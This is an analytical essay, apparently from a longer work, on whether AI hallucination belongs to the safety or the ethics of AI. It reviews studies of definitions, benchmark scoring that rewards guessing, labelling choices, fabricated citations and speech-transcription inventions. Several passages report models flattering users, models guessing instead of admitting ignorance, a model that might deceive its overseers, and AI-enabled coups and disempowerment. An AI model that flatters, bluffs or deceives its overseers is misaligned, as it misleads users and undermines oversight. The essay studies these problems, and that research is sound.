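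Harding and Kirk-Giannini defend their wide definition, which covers any research that aims to reduce harm from AI, against narrower ones. They argue that a good definition should explain why the field's standard projects belong together and should help to reduce harm, and that a definition limited to catastrophe does badly at both. Most technical safety work, they point out, uses current models and applies equally to smaller harms. For example, a model produces both hate speech and bomb-making instructions because of what was in its training text. They also argue that a narrow definition leads funders to rule out projects before comparing their merits, and lets companies talk about safety while resisting effective regulation. They conclude that AI companies should not have separate "ethics" and "safety" teams.

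Their quotations show that narrow definitions are in use, but not how common they are. They also cite *Concrete Problems* as an example of the wide view, although that paper set fairness and privacy aside.

A bigger difficulty for critics is that even broadening AI safety to cover every harm would leave out much of what they care about. Harding and Kirk-Giannini say that questions of power and legitimacy "are not naturally posed in the language of harm reduction", and that accountability aims mainly at justice for people who have already suffered harm. Their wide definition includes a tool that catches invented citations, but mostly excludes the question of whether OpenAI owed Roberto Mata anything.

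### Counting papers and people

In a 2024 study in *First Monday*, Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues examined the field's "epistemic culture", its shared ways of producing knowledge, by looking at online forums and career advice, forecasting, research papers and prize competitions. In *Whose Safety?*, Silva and Oduro (2026) summarise the study as describing a close-knit community that grew up mainly outside universities, with common funders and a shared concern about long-term catastrophe. Ahmed and colleagues concluded that the community's proposals had "converged around a narrow set of technical solutions". This kind of study can show how a community's habits reinforce one another, but not how many of the people who publish on safety belong to that community.

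Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, measured how often safety and ethics researchers work together. They collected 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025, used keywords and a language model to select 6,442, and mapped who had written papers together. Of the links between co-authors, 83.1% joined two people in the same field. Only 16.9% of safety-ethics pairs were within five links of each other, compared with 21.5% when they assigned the field labels at random.

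The divide is real, but the first figure probably overstates it. Of the 4,564 authors with at least two papers in the sample, 51% had work that matched keywords from both fields. The published percentages fit a calculation with only two groups, so the calculation seems to have either left these people out or assigned each of them to one field. Roytburg and Miller also warn that contact between the fields depends on a few people, because the best-connected 5% of authors lie on 88.1% of the shortest paths between the two. With random labels the figure was 86.4%, so the divide does not explain most of that concentration.

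Researchers who don't write papers together can still read each other's work, and some meet outside these conferences. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (François, Péran and colleagues, 2025) reports on a meeting about openness and safety. Its 20 authors include employees of Google DeepMind, Meta and Mistral, as well as Raji and Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry.

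In *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) reviewed 383 papers, mostly peer-reviewed, to challenge the idea that AI safety is all about human extinction. The largest group dealt with noise and outliers, meaning models that fail when their data is messy or unusual. The smallest of the eight risk categories was "undesirable behavior", which includes work on whether an AI agent would accept correction.

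This is good evidence against the view that the field consists of speculation about superintelligence, but it also supports those who call the field technical. Many of the abstracts mention society, trust and accountability, yet the eight types of risk mostly describe faults in a system or in the means of controlling it. The method contributed to this result, since Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh excluded papers specific to one area of use, which would rule out a study of chatbots in law offices. Their search also ended in November 2023 and left out online forums and most preprints.

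Silva and Oduro had a language model classify the titles and abstracts of 69,290 papers from ten conferences between 2020 and 2025. Safety papers grew from 0.5% of the total in 2020 to 6.4% in 2025, overtaking ethics papers at 6.0%. The 2,182 safety papers and 4,226 ethics papers used very different evidence.

| Share of papers that | Safety | Ethics |
|---|---|---|
| Use automated metrics | 93.8% | 68.5% |
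| Mention harm to people or social groups | 11.3% | 77.8% |
| Include a study of people | 1.1% | 10.5% |
| Draw on systems in actual use | 0.8% | 4.8% |
| Include an audit | 0.4% | 4.9% |

These figures are the best quantitative support for the framing claim. Only 28 of the safety papers were mainly about governance or policy. The same number dealt with scheming, dangerous capabilities, biological risk or keeping control of AI systems, so the conference papers cover the best-known catastrophic risks about as rarely as they cover institutions.

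Some of the contrast comes from the definitions. Silva and Oduro took a narrow definition of safety from the leading developers' own policies and put most work on bias and privacy under ethics, which makes safety papers likely to mention social harm less often. Of the 1,882 papers in their study that Roytburg and Miller had classified as safety, they put only 27% in that category. The definitions are a weaker explanation for why so few safety papers study people or systems in use, since researchers concerned with misuse or loss of control could also observe how people work with a model.

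### Social goals, technical methods

Some research has an openly social goal, such as making models fair, respectful or faithful to human values. *Structuring the Space of Sociotechnical Alignment* (Dönmez and Falenska, 2026) reviewed 281 such papers from the main archive of language-technology research. Three annotators read the titles and abstracts and labelled the model behaviour each paper was meant to achieve. The most common label was "underspecified". The most common approach, found in 75 papers, was to train models on people's ratings of the models' answers. Another 32 papers dealt with safety constraints such as refusing harmful requests. Many papers did not make clear whose judgments were used or why those people were the right ones to ask.

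In this literature, "sociotechnical" mostly means judging a model's output by a social standard. Dobbe uses the word for the whole arrangement of machines, people and rules. A paper can therefore be sociotechnical in the first sense and still treat hallucination as a technical problem.

Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, found a similar vagueness in 94 widely cited papers on aligning AI with human values. They report that 79% did not define or describe values and 91% did not identify whose values they meant. 82% used preferences in place of values, typically a person's or another model's choice of the better of two answers.

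The last figure is unsurprising, because Smart and colleagues drew their sample from papers that cite four influential works on training models with human feedback. The first is uncertain, because the annotators agreed on whether a paper defined values only a little more than they would have by chance (a kappa of 0.22, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). In one of the four influential works, OpenAI's researchers answered the critics' question directly, writing in 2022 that they had aligned their model to the preferences of "mostly our labelers and researchers", not to human values in general. Technical researchers can evidently see whose values they are using, but acknowledging this does not give other people a say in the choice.

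### Dobbe and the International AI Safety Report

Dobbe's response to the *International AI Safety Report* of January 2025 is the most detailed argument about a single document. Dobbe works in system safety, a discipline that engineers such as Nancy Leveson developed for software in settings where failures can kill. He starts with the report's glossary, which defines a system as one or more AI models combined with parts such as a user interface or a content filter. This definition omits the user, the user's training and the rules of the workplace.

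That boundary affects which remedies people consider. In *Mata v. Avianca*, a program that checks citations would fall inside it, while a ban on using chatbots for legal research, or a rule that whoever signs a filing must first read the cases, would fall outside. Dobbe sees the same split in the drafting of the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, where separate working groups handled technical and non-technical measures.

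The report concluded that no current method can reliably prevent even plainly unsafe outputs. Dobbe, who separates a model's reliability from a system's safety, takes this as a reason to arrange the work so that a bad output does no damage, or to keep the model out of that work altogether. An engineer might instead look for better methods. Dobbe adds that software, unlike a bridge, has no physical limits that stop its designers from adding more. When one company builds a product on another's model, the programmers are also further from the people who know the setting.

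He complains that talk of "unintended harm" shifts responsibility to users. He draws on the anthropologist Madeleine Elish's idea of a "moral crumple zone", in which the person closest to the machine absorbs the blame as the front of a car absorbs a crash.

Schwartz fits this description only in part. When OpenAI released ChatGPT in 2022, it warned that the program sometimes wrote plausible but incorrect answers, so the company could foresee such errors. But the warning was public, and Schwartz, unlike an ordinary user, had a lawyer's professional duty to check his sources. Both OpenAI and Schwartz could have prevented the harm, and calling it "unintended" does not settle how to divide the responsibility between them.

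Dobbe's criticism fits the 2025 report's remedies better than its account of harms. The report covered issues well beyond model faults, including job losses, market concentration, environmental damage, privacy and copyright, but its chapter on reducing risk concentrated on technical methods. A defender could reply that a general-purpose chatbot has too many uses for anyone to design each whole system in advance, so it makes sense to improve the one part those systems all share. Dobbe agrees that there are too many uses to design for, but concludes that people should use simpler models in many safety-critical settings.

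The second edition of the report, from February 2026, keeps the division into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. It lists fabricated information as a reliability problem and puts reliability under malfunctions, next to loss of control, so it still treats reliability as part of safety. Its approach to remedies is closer to Dobbe's, since it predicts that technical safeguards will miss some failures and discusses societal resilience, which includes preparing institutions to cope with those failures.

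### Whether hallucination belongs to AI safety

The international report counts fabricated information as a safety problem, but many researchers have treated it as something else. In 2016 Amodei and colleagues wrote that systems that only give people recommendations "typically have relatively limited potential to cause harm". ChatGPT's list of precedents was such a recommendation. Silva and Oduro grouped truthfulness with reliability, in a category separate from both safety and ethics. Only 17 of the 281 papers in Dönmez and Falenska's review concerned factual accuracy and consistency, and few of those presented the topic as a social matter.

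Jha, Svarc and Bagiński (2026), in *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities*, offer an explanation. They distinguish three things researchers mean when they call a system aligned:

- **Task reliability:** The system does what its developers and users want. Hallucination is a plain failure of this kind.
- **Social judiciousness:** The system does not create or worsen harmful trends in society. Hallucination matters here because it can spread misinformation.
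- **Takeover avoidance:** The system does not pursue goals of its own against human interests. Here, reducing hallucination could even be unwelcome, because a more accurate model is also more capable and might be better at deceiving the people who oversee it.

Jha and colleagues do not measure the last effect but suggest it as a subject for research. Their distinction still shows that the same engineering success can be progress to some researchers and a possible danger to others. Under Harding and Kirk-Giannini's definition, a method for reducing false citations counts as AI safety work when a team uses it to protect lawyers' clients, but not when a team uses it only to win a benchmark.

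A critic who makes the same criticism of hallucination research and AI safety therefore needs separate evidence for each. The forums and funders that Ahmed and colleagues studied do not explain why people who work on summaries treat false statements as errors. Proof that talk of catastrophe distracts the public would not show that counting false citations also does. Equally, a well-designed test of factual accuracy does not refute the criticism of the rest of the field.

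The records suggest a different complaint about hallucination, that neither the safety nor the ethics community clearly takes responsibility for it. Safety researchers can leave it to product teams as a quality problem. In Silva and Oduro's sample, fairness and privacy account for about two thirds of ethics papers, while misinformation and public discourse account for 4.4%. Questions about who should check a chatbot's answers and who should pay for the mistakes do not clearly belong to either field, but nothing prevents people from asking them, and lawyers and philosophers have done so.

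### Whose safety

In their 2023 *Science* editorial *AI safety on whose terms?*, Seth Lazar and Alondra Nelson argue that no group of experts, and certainly not technologists alone, should decide which harms matter and which values a safe system should follow. This objection would apply even if every safety researcher studied institutions, because the researchers would still be making these choices for everyone else.

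In 2024, Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres criticised the AI safety movement by tracing much of it to a group of beliefs they call TESCREAL. The acronym includes transhumanism, effective altruism (a movement to find the most effective ways to do good) and longtermism (the view that the far future matters enormously). They argue that these beliefs inherited eugenic ideas about ranking human intelligence, and that they combine a promise of utopia with a threat of extinction.

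A field's origins can help explain why some harms seem more important to its members, but they do not determine what it studies now. Several founders of modern statistics were eugenicists, though critics of racial inequality now routinely use their methods. Much of the work that Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh reviewed, such as research on noisy data, is also only weakly linked to the field's origins in longtermism.

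Silva and Oduro turned a similar criticism into predictions. They drew on the Jamaican theorist Sylvia Wynter, who argued that Western thought treats one kind of person, the white middle-class man, as if he were the whole of humanity. They reasoned that if AI safety does the same, researchers will describe harm to Black people as bias rather than as a safety problem. They stated in advance what results would count against this. Of the 2,182 safety papers, 8 mentioned race and none named Black communities. Across both fields, they found 254 papers focused on race, and 3 of these described the racial harm in the language of safety.

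The first result partly reflects the definition, which classed work on bias as ethics. The second is more robust because Silva and Oduro coded the language separately from the category. Their strongest examples are papers showing that toxic-language filters and some kinds of alignment training disadvantage speakers of African American English. Researchers presented this harm as a matter of ethics even though a safety measure caused it.

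The label matters because the two fields do not seem to have the same influence on companies. According to Silva and Oduro, most leading developers' safety policies set thresholds for weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, but not for discrimination. The exceptions are NVIDIA, which covers large-scale unlawful discrimination, and Cohere, which covers discriminatory outcomes in ordinary use. This supports their practical point better than it supports Wynter's theory, since ordinary academic specialisation would produce much the same pattern of papers.

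### Power as a safety topic

Safety researchers can reply that some of their colleagues study power directly. The best-known example, *Gradual Disempowerment* (Jan Kulveit, David Krueger and colleagues, January 2025), argues that people could lose control of their future without any AI system rebelling. Economies, governments and cultures have served human interests partly because they needed human workers, taxpayers, soldiers and audiences. As AI takes over those roles, institutions have less reason to respond to people. A state that gets most of its revenue from taxing AI companies, for example, depends less on its citizens' work, much as an oil-rich state does. Each change also makes the others harder to resist, because people who lose economic power have less political influence too.

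In April 2025 Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar published a report on AI-enabled coups. People who seize power have always needed the cooperation of soldiers and officials, who can refuse. A small group that controls advanced AI might not need them. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommend, among other things, checking models for hidden loyalties and preventing a few people in a company or government from having sole access to the most capable systems.

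These researchers work within the field. Davidson and Hadshar helped write the *International AI Safety Report* for 2026, as did Raymond Douglas and David Duvenaud, who also helped write *Gradual Disempowerment*. The systemic risks covered in the 2026 report include effects on jobs and on people's ability to make their own decisions. The claim that AI safety research is only about the model is therefore false.

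It may still fairly describe most conference papers. The counts by Silva and Oduro and by Roytburg and Miller leave out reports from research institutes, where much of the work on power appears, so nobody has measured that work's share of the whole field. Its subject also differs from the critics'. *Gradual Disempowerment* is mainly about the influence humanity could lose to AI, while Silva and Oduro would ask which people have that influence now, since a miner's family in Lesotho has less of it than the owner of an AI company.

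Jha and colleagues recommend keeping policy goals, such as preventing gradual disempowerment, separate from the properties that researchers try to build into models. Their own example shows how hard that is. Researchers who worry that chatbots flatter people into false beliefs might give a model better access to established facts and train it to contradict users more often. That would also give the company that chooses those facts more power to override what its users think.

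## What proofs and benchmarks explain, and the choices inside them

The field has good explanations of hallucination, although counting its papers shows only what it concentrates on. Kalai and colleagues trace false answers to how developers train and test language models. At some steps in their argument, somebody has to make a choice that no proof can settle.

### Why a well-read model makes things up

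In pretraining, the first stage of training, a model learns to imitate a large body of text. Kalai and colleagues show why a model that had read only true sentences would usually still write some false ones, by comparing writing with the easier task of judging whether a sentence is true.

Imagine an exam in which half the sentences are true and come from the kind of text the model learned from. The other half are plausible falsehoods that the examiner picks at random, and the candidate has to tell the two apart. A language model can sit this exam because it gives every sentence a probability. The examiner takes the model to accept a sentence if that probability is higher than one divided by the number of plausible falsehoods. The model can go wrong on either half:

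1. It may accept some of the false sentences. Each of these has a probability above the cut-off, so a model that accepts a tenth of the falsehoods will write false sentences at least a tenth of the time.
2. It may reject some of the true sentences. If those make up a tenth of the training text, a model that matches the text overall must also spend about a tenth of its output on sentences below the cut-off. Plausible falsehoods vastly outnumber truths, so nearly all of that output will be false.

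Each half of the exam carries half the marks, so the two shares add up to twice the overall error rate. The result is a lower limit on how often the model writes something false:

writing errors ≥ 2 × judging errors − (number of truths ÷ number of falsehoods) − δ

The last term, δ, is the gap between how often the model and the training text produce sentences above the cut-off. It should be small after pretraining, because a model with a large gap could improve its predictions just by rescaling its probabilities, and training would normally make that improvement.

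A model has the most trouble telling true statements from false ones when the facts follow no pattern. A person's name gives no clue to their birthday, so a model that was never trained on the date cannot tell a true sentence about it from a false one. Kalai and colleagues use an idea of Alan Turing's to estimate how many such facts a model has missed. If a birdwatcher has logged 100 sightings, and 20 are of species that appear in the log only once, the chance that the next bird belongs to a new species is about 20%. Similarly, if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, a pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthday facts wrong. The dates that appear once are used to estimate how many are missing from the text, and the model may well reproduce those dates correctly. The exact theorem subtracts a correction for the size of the training set, which is about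 12 percentage points for a million examples and half a point for a billion.

Any system that learns to match the overall pattern of a text will fill in the facts it lacks with plausible ones, even if it doesn't produce one token at a time. Critics who blame hallucination on "autocomplete" are therefore wrong, at least about this kind of error.

Some errors have other causes. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", it answered 2 or 3 in ten trials, probably in part because models work with tokens, not letters. A reasoning model from the same company spelled the word out and got the right answer, 1. Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, study cases where a model has the facts but still gives a wrong answer. Asked whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away, many models recommend walking, because short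 distances and walking go together in their training text, even though the car has to be there to be washed. On 500 everyday questions of this type, error rates ran from 3.6% for Gemini to 36.4% for DeepSeek. In another test, models had to choose between two similar scientists after reading a fact that ruled one out. They often chose the wrong one even though they got that fact right when asked about it separately. Teaching a model to admit ignorance may do little to prevent errors like these, because ignorance did not cause them.

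### Why tests reward a guess

After pretraining, developers refine the model and could train it to respond "I don't know", but Kalai and colleagues think the usual tests discourage them from doing so. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or an abstention. Even a model with only 5% confidence in its answer can therefore gain a point by guessing, with no penalty if it is wrong. If two models differ only in that one abstains when unsure and the other always guesses, the one that guesses will rank higher.

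Hallucination tests already exist, but Kalai and colleagues argue that a few of them cannot outweigh all the other tests. Their "socio-technical mitigation" is to change how existing, widely followed tests are scored and get influential leaderboards to adopt the change.

If scoring and training matter this much, models with similar abilities should differ a lot in how readily they admit ignorance, and they do. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II* (Şenol, Bernard and Liu, 2026) tested 14 models on 3,000 questions that they had little or no basis for answering. The questions asked about things that do not exist, events after the model's training ended, very obscure facts, or details missing from a document in the prompt. The models' combined scores, which reward restraint and realistic confidence, ranged from 0.31 to 0.81. The models did almost perfectly when the document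 contained the answer, so poor reading does not explain the gap.

This result is awkward for the claim that engineers treat hallucination as purely a fault in the model. Kalai and colleagues say the fault persists because of an institution, the leaderboard, and the incentives it creates. But that institution is small, made up mostly of researchers and the companies they work for, and the explanation doesn't extend beyond it. A critic could accept all of it and still ask why companies care so much about their rank, and whether customers would keep paying for a chatbot that declined to answer half their questions. The remedy would not require courts, regulators or buyers to do anything.

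### What a wrong answer should cost

The new scoring rule is simple. The tester chooses a confidence threshold *t* between 0 and 1 and states it in the instructions. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs *t*/(1 − *t*) points. If the model's chance of being right is *p*, the expected score from answering is

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*)

This is above zero when *p*(1 − *t*) is greater than *t*(1 − *p*), which simplifies to *p* being greater than *t*. The model therefore does best by answering when its confidence is above the threshold and abstaining when it is below. For a model that is 60% confident, the rule works out as follows:

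| Threshold *t* | Cost of a wrong answer | Expected score from answering | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | +0.6 | Answer |
| 0.5 | 1 | +0.2 | Answer |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.6 | Abstain |
| 0.9 | 9 | −3.0 | Abstain |

(Kalai and colleagues give the cost at 0.75 as 2, but their own formula gives 3.)

The rows use the same model, question and evidence, and differ only in how bad a false answer is compared with no answer. At a threshold of 0.75, one false answer cancels out three correct ones, and people disagree about whether that is the right penalty.

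Suppose a tenant facing eviction asks a chatbot whether the law gives her more time, and the chatbot is 60% confident of a particular rule. She cannot afford a lawyer, so a lead that is probably right may help her a lot, especially if she can check it at a library. If the rule does not exist, her landlord has to pay someone to find that out, and a judge loses an afternoon. A high threshold for answering protects the landlord and the judge but leaves the tenant with nothing. In *Mata v. Avianca*, much of the burden of the false answers fell on the airline and the court, although neither had asked ChatGPT anything. The proof establishes what a model should do once somebody has chosen *t*, but not how much the tenant's missing answer should count against the judge's lost afternoon.

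Kalai and colleagues acknowledge this, writing that the ideal penalty would reflect real harms but is impractical because harms vary with the problem, the application and the users. They would accept thresholds that are "somewhat arbitrary or even random", as long as the instructions state them. The same model can then serve different people. The tenant could ask for answers in which the model is more than 50% confident, and a law clerk could set the threshold at 90%.

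This is a good reply to the charge of depoliticisation, because it lets people see the choice and argue about it. In Habermas's terms, it separates the technical question of how a model should behave at a given threshold from the practical question of which threshold to use. It does not settle who answers the practical question. Most people will never set a threshold, so the default matters, and the company that runs a chatbot can set it in the instructions the model receives before a user types anything. Even a tenant who picks her own threshold has no particular reason to consider the judge's time.

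### Whether hallucination is inevitable

Some researchers go further than Kalai and colleagues and argue that no language model can be free of hallucination. Xu and colleagues made this argument in 2024, and *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (Mohsin, Umer and colleagues, 2025) sets out a version of the proof. It uses a method that Georg Cantor invented in the nineteenth century to show that some infinities are larger than others.

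Every possible model can be put in an ordered list, and so can every possible question. One can then define the correct answer to the first question as something other than the first model's answer, the correct answer to the second question as something other than the second model's answer, and so on down the list. Every model is then wrong about at least one question. More training does not help, because a model with more training is another model on the list.

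The proof is valid, but Mohsin and colleagues construct its "truth" as a function that disagrees with every model. It shows that no model could be right in every conceivable world, which does not mean that any model must be wrong about the capital of France or the docket number of a case. One wrong answer per model would also be a very small problem if nobody asked the question that produced it.

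Mohsin and colleagues' second theorem is that each model fails on infinitely many questions. Their printed formula doesn't prove this because it matches each model with only one question, but the proof is easy to repair by using a list that keeps returning to every model. Infinitely many failures can still be rare. For example, there are infinitely many powers of ten, but hardly anyone picks one when asked for a number.

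Their third theorem is about whether a given computer program will ever finish running, a question people do ask. Turing proved in 1936 that no method can answer this correctly for every program, so a model that always answers yes or no must be wrong about infinitely many programs.

But the model in that theorem has no third option. In the first proof, too, any reply other than the correct answer counts as a hallucination, including "I don't know". Mohsin and colleagues note that a model could refuse to answer, but say that this "reveals incompleteness". They are right, but incompleteness is a different fault from falsehood, and Steven Schwartz would have been much better off if ChatGPT had refused to answer him. The proofs establish that no model can answer everything correctly. Kalai and colleagues make the same point by describing a program that never hallucinates but is not much use.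 It has a calculator and a database of questions and answers, so it can give the chemical symbol for gold and the sum of 3 and 8, but it returns "I don't know" for everything else.

The practical problem is therefore choosing a threshold that balances how much a model answers against how often it is wrong. Critics who call hallucination "constitutive" of language models can find support in Mohsin and colleagues, who call it "intrinsic". But a company with an unreliable product could also use the theorem as an excuse, since it is hard to blame anyone for errors that follow from mathematics. That would be a bad excuse, because the company decides how readily its model abstains.

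### Who decides that an answer is wrong

The proofs assume that every plausible sentence is either valid or an error. On an actual test, someone has to decide which sentences are valid. The worked examples Liu and colleagues give for their definition show how much that decision depends on the chosen reference world and the rule for resolving conflicts between sources.

In one example, a model summarises an article about a company's quarterly earnings. The stated rules are that the article describes the events completely and authoritatively, and that no outside knowledge may override it. These rules make sense for testing whether a summary is accurate, but they also mean that a faithful summary of a misleading press release contains no hallucination. In another example, a user says that Freedonia lies on the east coast above New York and asks for its capital. The program finds a document that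 describes Freedonia as a fictional country in a Marx Brothers film. Because the rules rank documents above the user's statements, the answer "Freedstadt" counts as a hallucination. A novelist who wanted help inventing Freedonia would need a rule that ranks the user's statements above documents.

A definition that requires evaluators to state which source they treat as authoritative makes that choice explicit, but it doesn't tell them how to choose, and much depends on what they decide. Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026) measured how much in *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*. They had three small models answer 300 questions each. A person then labelled all 900 answers, counting an answer as a hallucination only if it contradicted the reference answer or included a false detail. A second person independently labelled 300 of them and mostly agreed with the first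 (kappa 0.81).

Researchers usually leave this work to software, so Valjakka and colleagues also had AI models label the answers. They first gave the models a stricter rule than the human labeller's, counting anything the reference answer did not support as a hallucination. For example, if the reference answer is "Paris", the reply "Paris, which is on the Seine" counts as a hallucination. GPT-5.4 labelled 99% of one model's answers as hallucinations under this rule and 59% under the human labeller's rule, compared with the human's 51%. Claude Opus 4.7's figures for the same answers were 54% and 52%, apparently because it applied the first rule more leniently.

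These results give critics a good reason to distrust any hallucination rate reported without a labelling rule. They don't support the stronger view that the labels are a matter of opinion, because two people working separately reached nearly the same results once the rule was clear. A measurement can depend on a convention and still be good, though the convention affects who gets noticed. A country's unemployment rate, for example, leaves out people who have stopped looking for work.

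### Leaving out the questions people argue about

Researchers can avoid disputes over labels by using only questions whose answers are undisputed. OpenAI designed SimpleQA so that each question has a single answer nobody can reasonably contest. Kalai and colleagues similarly assume, in their theorem about birthdays, that each question has one correct answer and one way of writing it. They concede that sorting answers into right, wrong and "I don't know" is a "false trichotomy", since some errors are much worse than others.

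Leaving political disputes out of a test is sound measurement. If a test asked whether the hospital nurses were right to strike, its scores would depend on the politics of whoever wrote the answer key, and companies seeking high scores would train their models to share those politics. Critics who object to experts deciding what is true should welcome that omission.

Leaving the strike out of a test does not look much like depoliticisation either, at least not yet, because people can still argue about the strike. The problem arises when people use the score for another purpose. For example, a city council might want a chatbot to answer residents' questions about housing, and the supplier might report a very low hallucination rate. That rate covers names, dates and other facts with one answer, but many residents will ask whether rent control works, and the supplier has decided how the chatbot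 replies to that. If the councillors take the rate as proof that the chatbot can be trusted on housing, a political matter passes from the council to a company without a vote. The omission then has a depoliticising effect, even though it was good practice in the test. Researchers could interview buyers to find out how often they make this mistake.

A test might include contested questions without taking sides by checking whether an answer reports the dispute accurately. "Most economists think rent control reduces the supply of housing, but some disagree" is a claim about economists, and surveys can test it. This would catch the "consensus illusion" that Li and colleagues worry about, in which an answer presents one view as if everyone held it. Current definitions can miss that error. Liu and colleagues' definition excludes claims that the evaluator cannot settle, so a chatbot that always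 argued for the same side could still be recorded as having no hallucinations. But someone would have to decide whose disagreement counts, since tenants also have views on rent control and a survey of economists leaves them out.

### What a low rate means

Even for questions with one answer, a hallucination rate can mean several things, depending on which denominator the evaluator uses. The SimpleQA results for o4-mini and the newer, more cautious gpt-5-thinking-mini are an example.

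| Wrong answers as a share of | o4-mini | gpt-5-thinking-mini |
|---|---|---|
| All questions | 75% | 26% |
| Questions not answered correctly | 99% | 33% |
| Answers given | 76% | 54% |

The firm Artificial Analysis uses the middle row as the hallucination rate in AA-Omniscience, its test of factual knowledge. This is a reasonable measure of restraint, because it shows how often a model makes something up when it doesn't know the answer. Someone reading an answer from the newer model would instead want to know the chance that it is false, which is in the last row. More than half of that model's answers to these difficult questions were still wrong.

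Rates also go out of date quickly. In *The shelf life of LLM findings*, Queen and Zou (2026) repeated the original tests for 50 widely cited findings about language models, using 20 models released between July 2024 and September 2026. They fitted a trend to each finding and called the finding "expired" if no more than a fifth of the original effect remained by the end of that period. Of the 50 findings, 22 had expired, 17 had weakened, 8 had persisted and 3 had grown stronger.

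The finding that language models often invent references is among those that no longer hold. In 2023 Walters and Wilder asked ChatGPT for short literature reviews and found that 55% of the works it cited did not exist. When Queen and Zou sent the same prompts to GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, they rarely got a fabricated citation. *The Shelf Life of LLM findings* (Turner, 2026), a commentary on the study, puts the fabrication rate of the best current models at or near zero.

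Fabricated citations, the textbook hallucination and the cause of the trouble in Mata, have almost disappeared from the best models. This is the engineers' best evidence, because we would not expect it if hallucination were the essence of language models. It is also a warning to critics such as Zupančič, who drew conclusions from the error rates of early 2025. The result does not show why companies fixed the problem. Better tests may have helped, but so may the embarrassment of having their products' fabrications read out in court.

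The best models' test results also differ from what ends up in print. Yin (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, checked 111 million references in 2.5 million scientific papers and conservatively estimated that papers from 2025 alone contained 146,932 citations to works that do not exist. Moderation and journal review caught only a fraction of them. Many researchers presumably used older or weaker models than those in the Stanford retest, so the two findings are compatible, and the numbers for 2026 may be lower. But Queen and Zou also found that some recent models still invent references, and by their definition a finding can expire while remaining strong in individual models. An engineer can judge whether the problem is solved by looking at the best model, but a journal editor has to deal with the output of whatever models people used.

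Yin also found that the invented citations gave extra credit to men and to scholars who were already prominent. A test that only counted fabricated citations would have missed this. Yin found it by using the same kind of automated, large-scale checking that critics call narrow to examine who received the credit.

### Flattery has no docket number

The 11 findings that persisted or grew stronger give critics more support, because most concern preferences and judgment, where there is often no single right answer. Vladimir Gubailovsky (2026), in the Russian magazine TechInsider, reports that one stereotype, in which models describe Black women as "resilient", lasted for more than three years, while models stopped overthinking simple sums within about six weeks. A single story that calls a Black woman resilient contains no error, and the pattern appears only across many stories, much as the slant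 in a chatbot's summaries of strikes would.

The division has exceptions. One of the three findings that grew stronger is that models choose "random" numbers unevenly, which has no obvious political content. Some social faults also faded, including a tendency to give more non-answers in Arabic than in English.

In the study, 6 of 11 findings about sycophancy and deception no longer held, including models' tendency to abandon a correct answer when a user challenges it. Only the tendency to praise whatever the user already prefers grew stronger. This supports a narrower claim than Gubailovsky's headline that models flatter users more and more.

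Other studies show a similar split. *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases* (2026) tested 38 models in situations such as a contemptuous user insisting that 5 × 9 is 54. The oldest third of the models gave in 43% of the time, compared with 23% for those released since mid-2025. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) examined the advice that 102 models gave to people leaning towards a decision. Every model offered more considerations in favour of the person's leaning than against it, and newer models were neither better nor worse.

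So models have become better at standing by a fact, but apparently no better at telling people the drawbacks of their plans. When a model gives up a fact, the error can be checked against a correct answer, because 5 × 9 is 45 whatever the user says. But a model can play down drawbacks using only true sentences. If someone wants to leave a steady job and open a restaurant, a reply with five accurate reasons for doing it and one against would pass any fact-check.

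The history of GPT-4o only partly fits the interest claim, which would predict that companies fix the errors that embarrass them and keep the flattery that pleases customers. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made the model excessively praise almost any idea, including harmful ones. The company admitted that it had relied too heavily on users' immediate likes and dislikes in training, so the flattery did come from giving customers what they seemed to want. But OpenAI withdrew the update within days because customers complained.

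## Who bears the errors, and whether talk of catastrophe distracts

A hallucination rate is an average over everyone who uses a system, so it can fall while some people still get more than their share of the errors. The clearest evidence about who those people are comes from speech-to-text software, where errors are easy to identify because anyone can check the transcript against the recording.

### Sentences nobody said

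OpenAI released its speech-to-text system, Whisper, in September 2022. The following spring, for *Careless Whisper* (2024), Koenecke, Choi and colleagues used it to transcribe 13,140 short recordings of interviews with 437 people in the United States. Some had aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke, and the rest formed a control group. The interviewees talked about their lives, described pictures and retold fairy tales.

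Whisper transcribed real speech in much the same way each time, but the passages it invented usually changed between runs. To find these passages, the researchers therefore ran every recording twice, in April and May 2023, and picked out those where the two transcripts differed by several words and were longer than a human transcript. They then checked the selected recordings by hand. One speaker had said only "pick the bread and peanut butter". Whisper's first transcript added a passage about softened butter in a mixing bowl, and its second added one about an egg wash.

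They confirmed inventions in 187 recordings, or 1.4%. This is probably an undercount, since the method misses any invention that was the same in both transcriptions. They judged 38% of the invented transcripts harmful because the text added violence, false details about people, or false authority such as a made-up web address. In one, a remark about a boy and an umbrella became a story about a "terror knife" and several killings. The harmful category also includes milder cases, such as a retelling of Cinderella that ends by thanking viewers for watching. The study did not trace any transcript's use in a hospital or a court, so the harm is potential in every case.

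Whisper invented text in 1.7% of the recordings of people with aphasia and 1.2% of those of the control group. The gap was slightly wider, 1.8% against 1.1%, when Koenecke and colleagues compared speakers of similar age, education and background. They suspected that pauses explained the difference. On average, 41% of a recording of someone with aphasia contained no speech, compared with 15% for the control group, and Whisper seems to fill some of that silence with likely text. Recordings with more silence did produce more invented text. Once the researchers adjusted for silence and word count, the effect of aphasia was only marginally significant.

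### What the average leaves out

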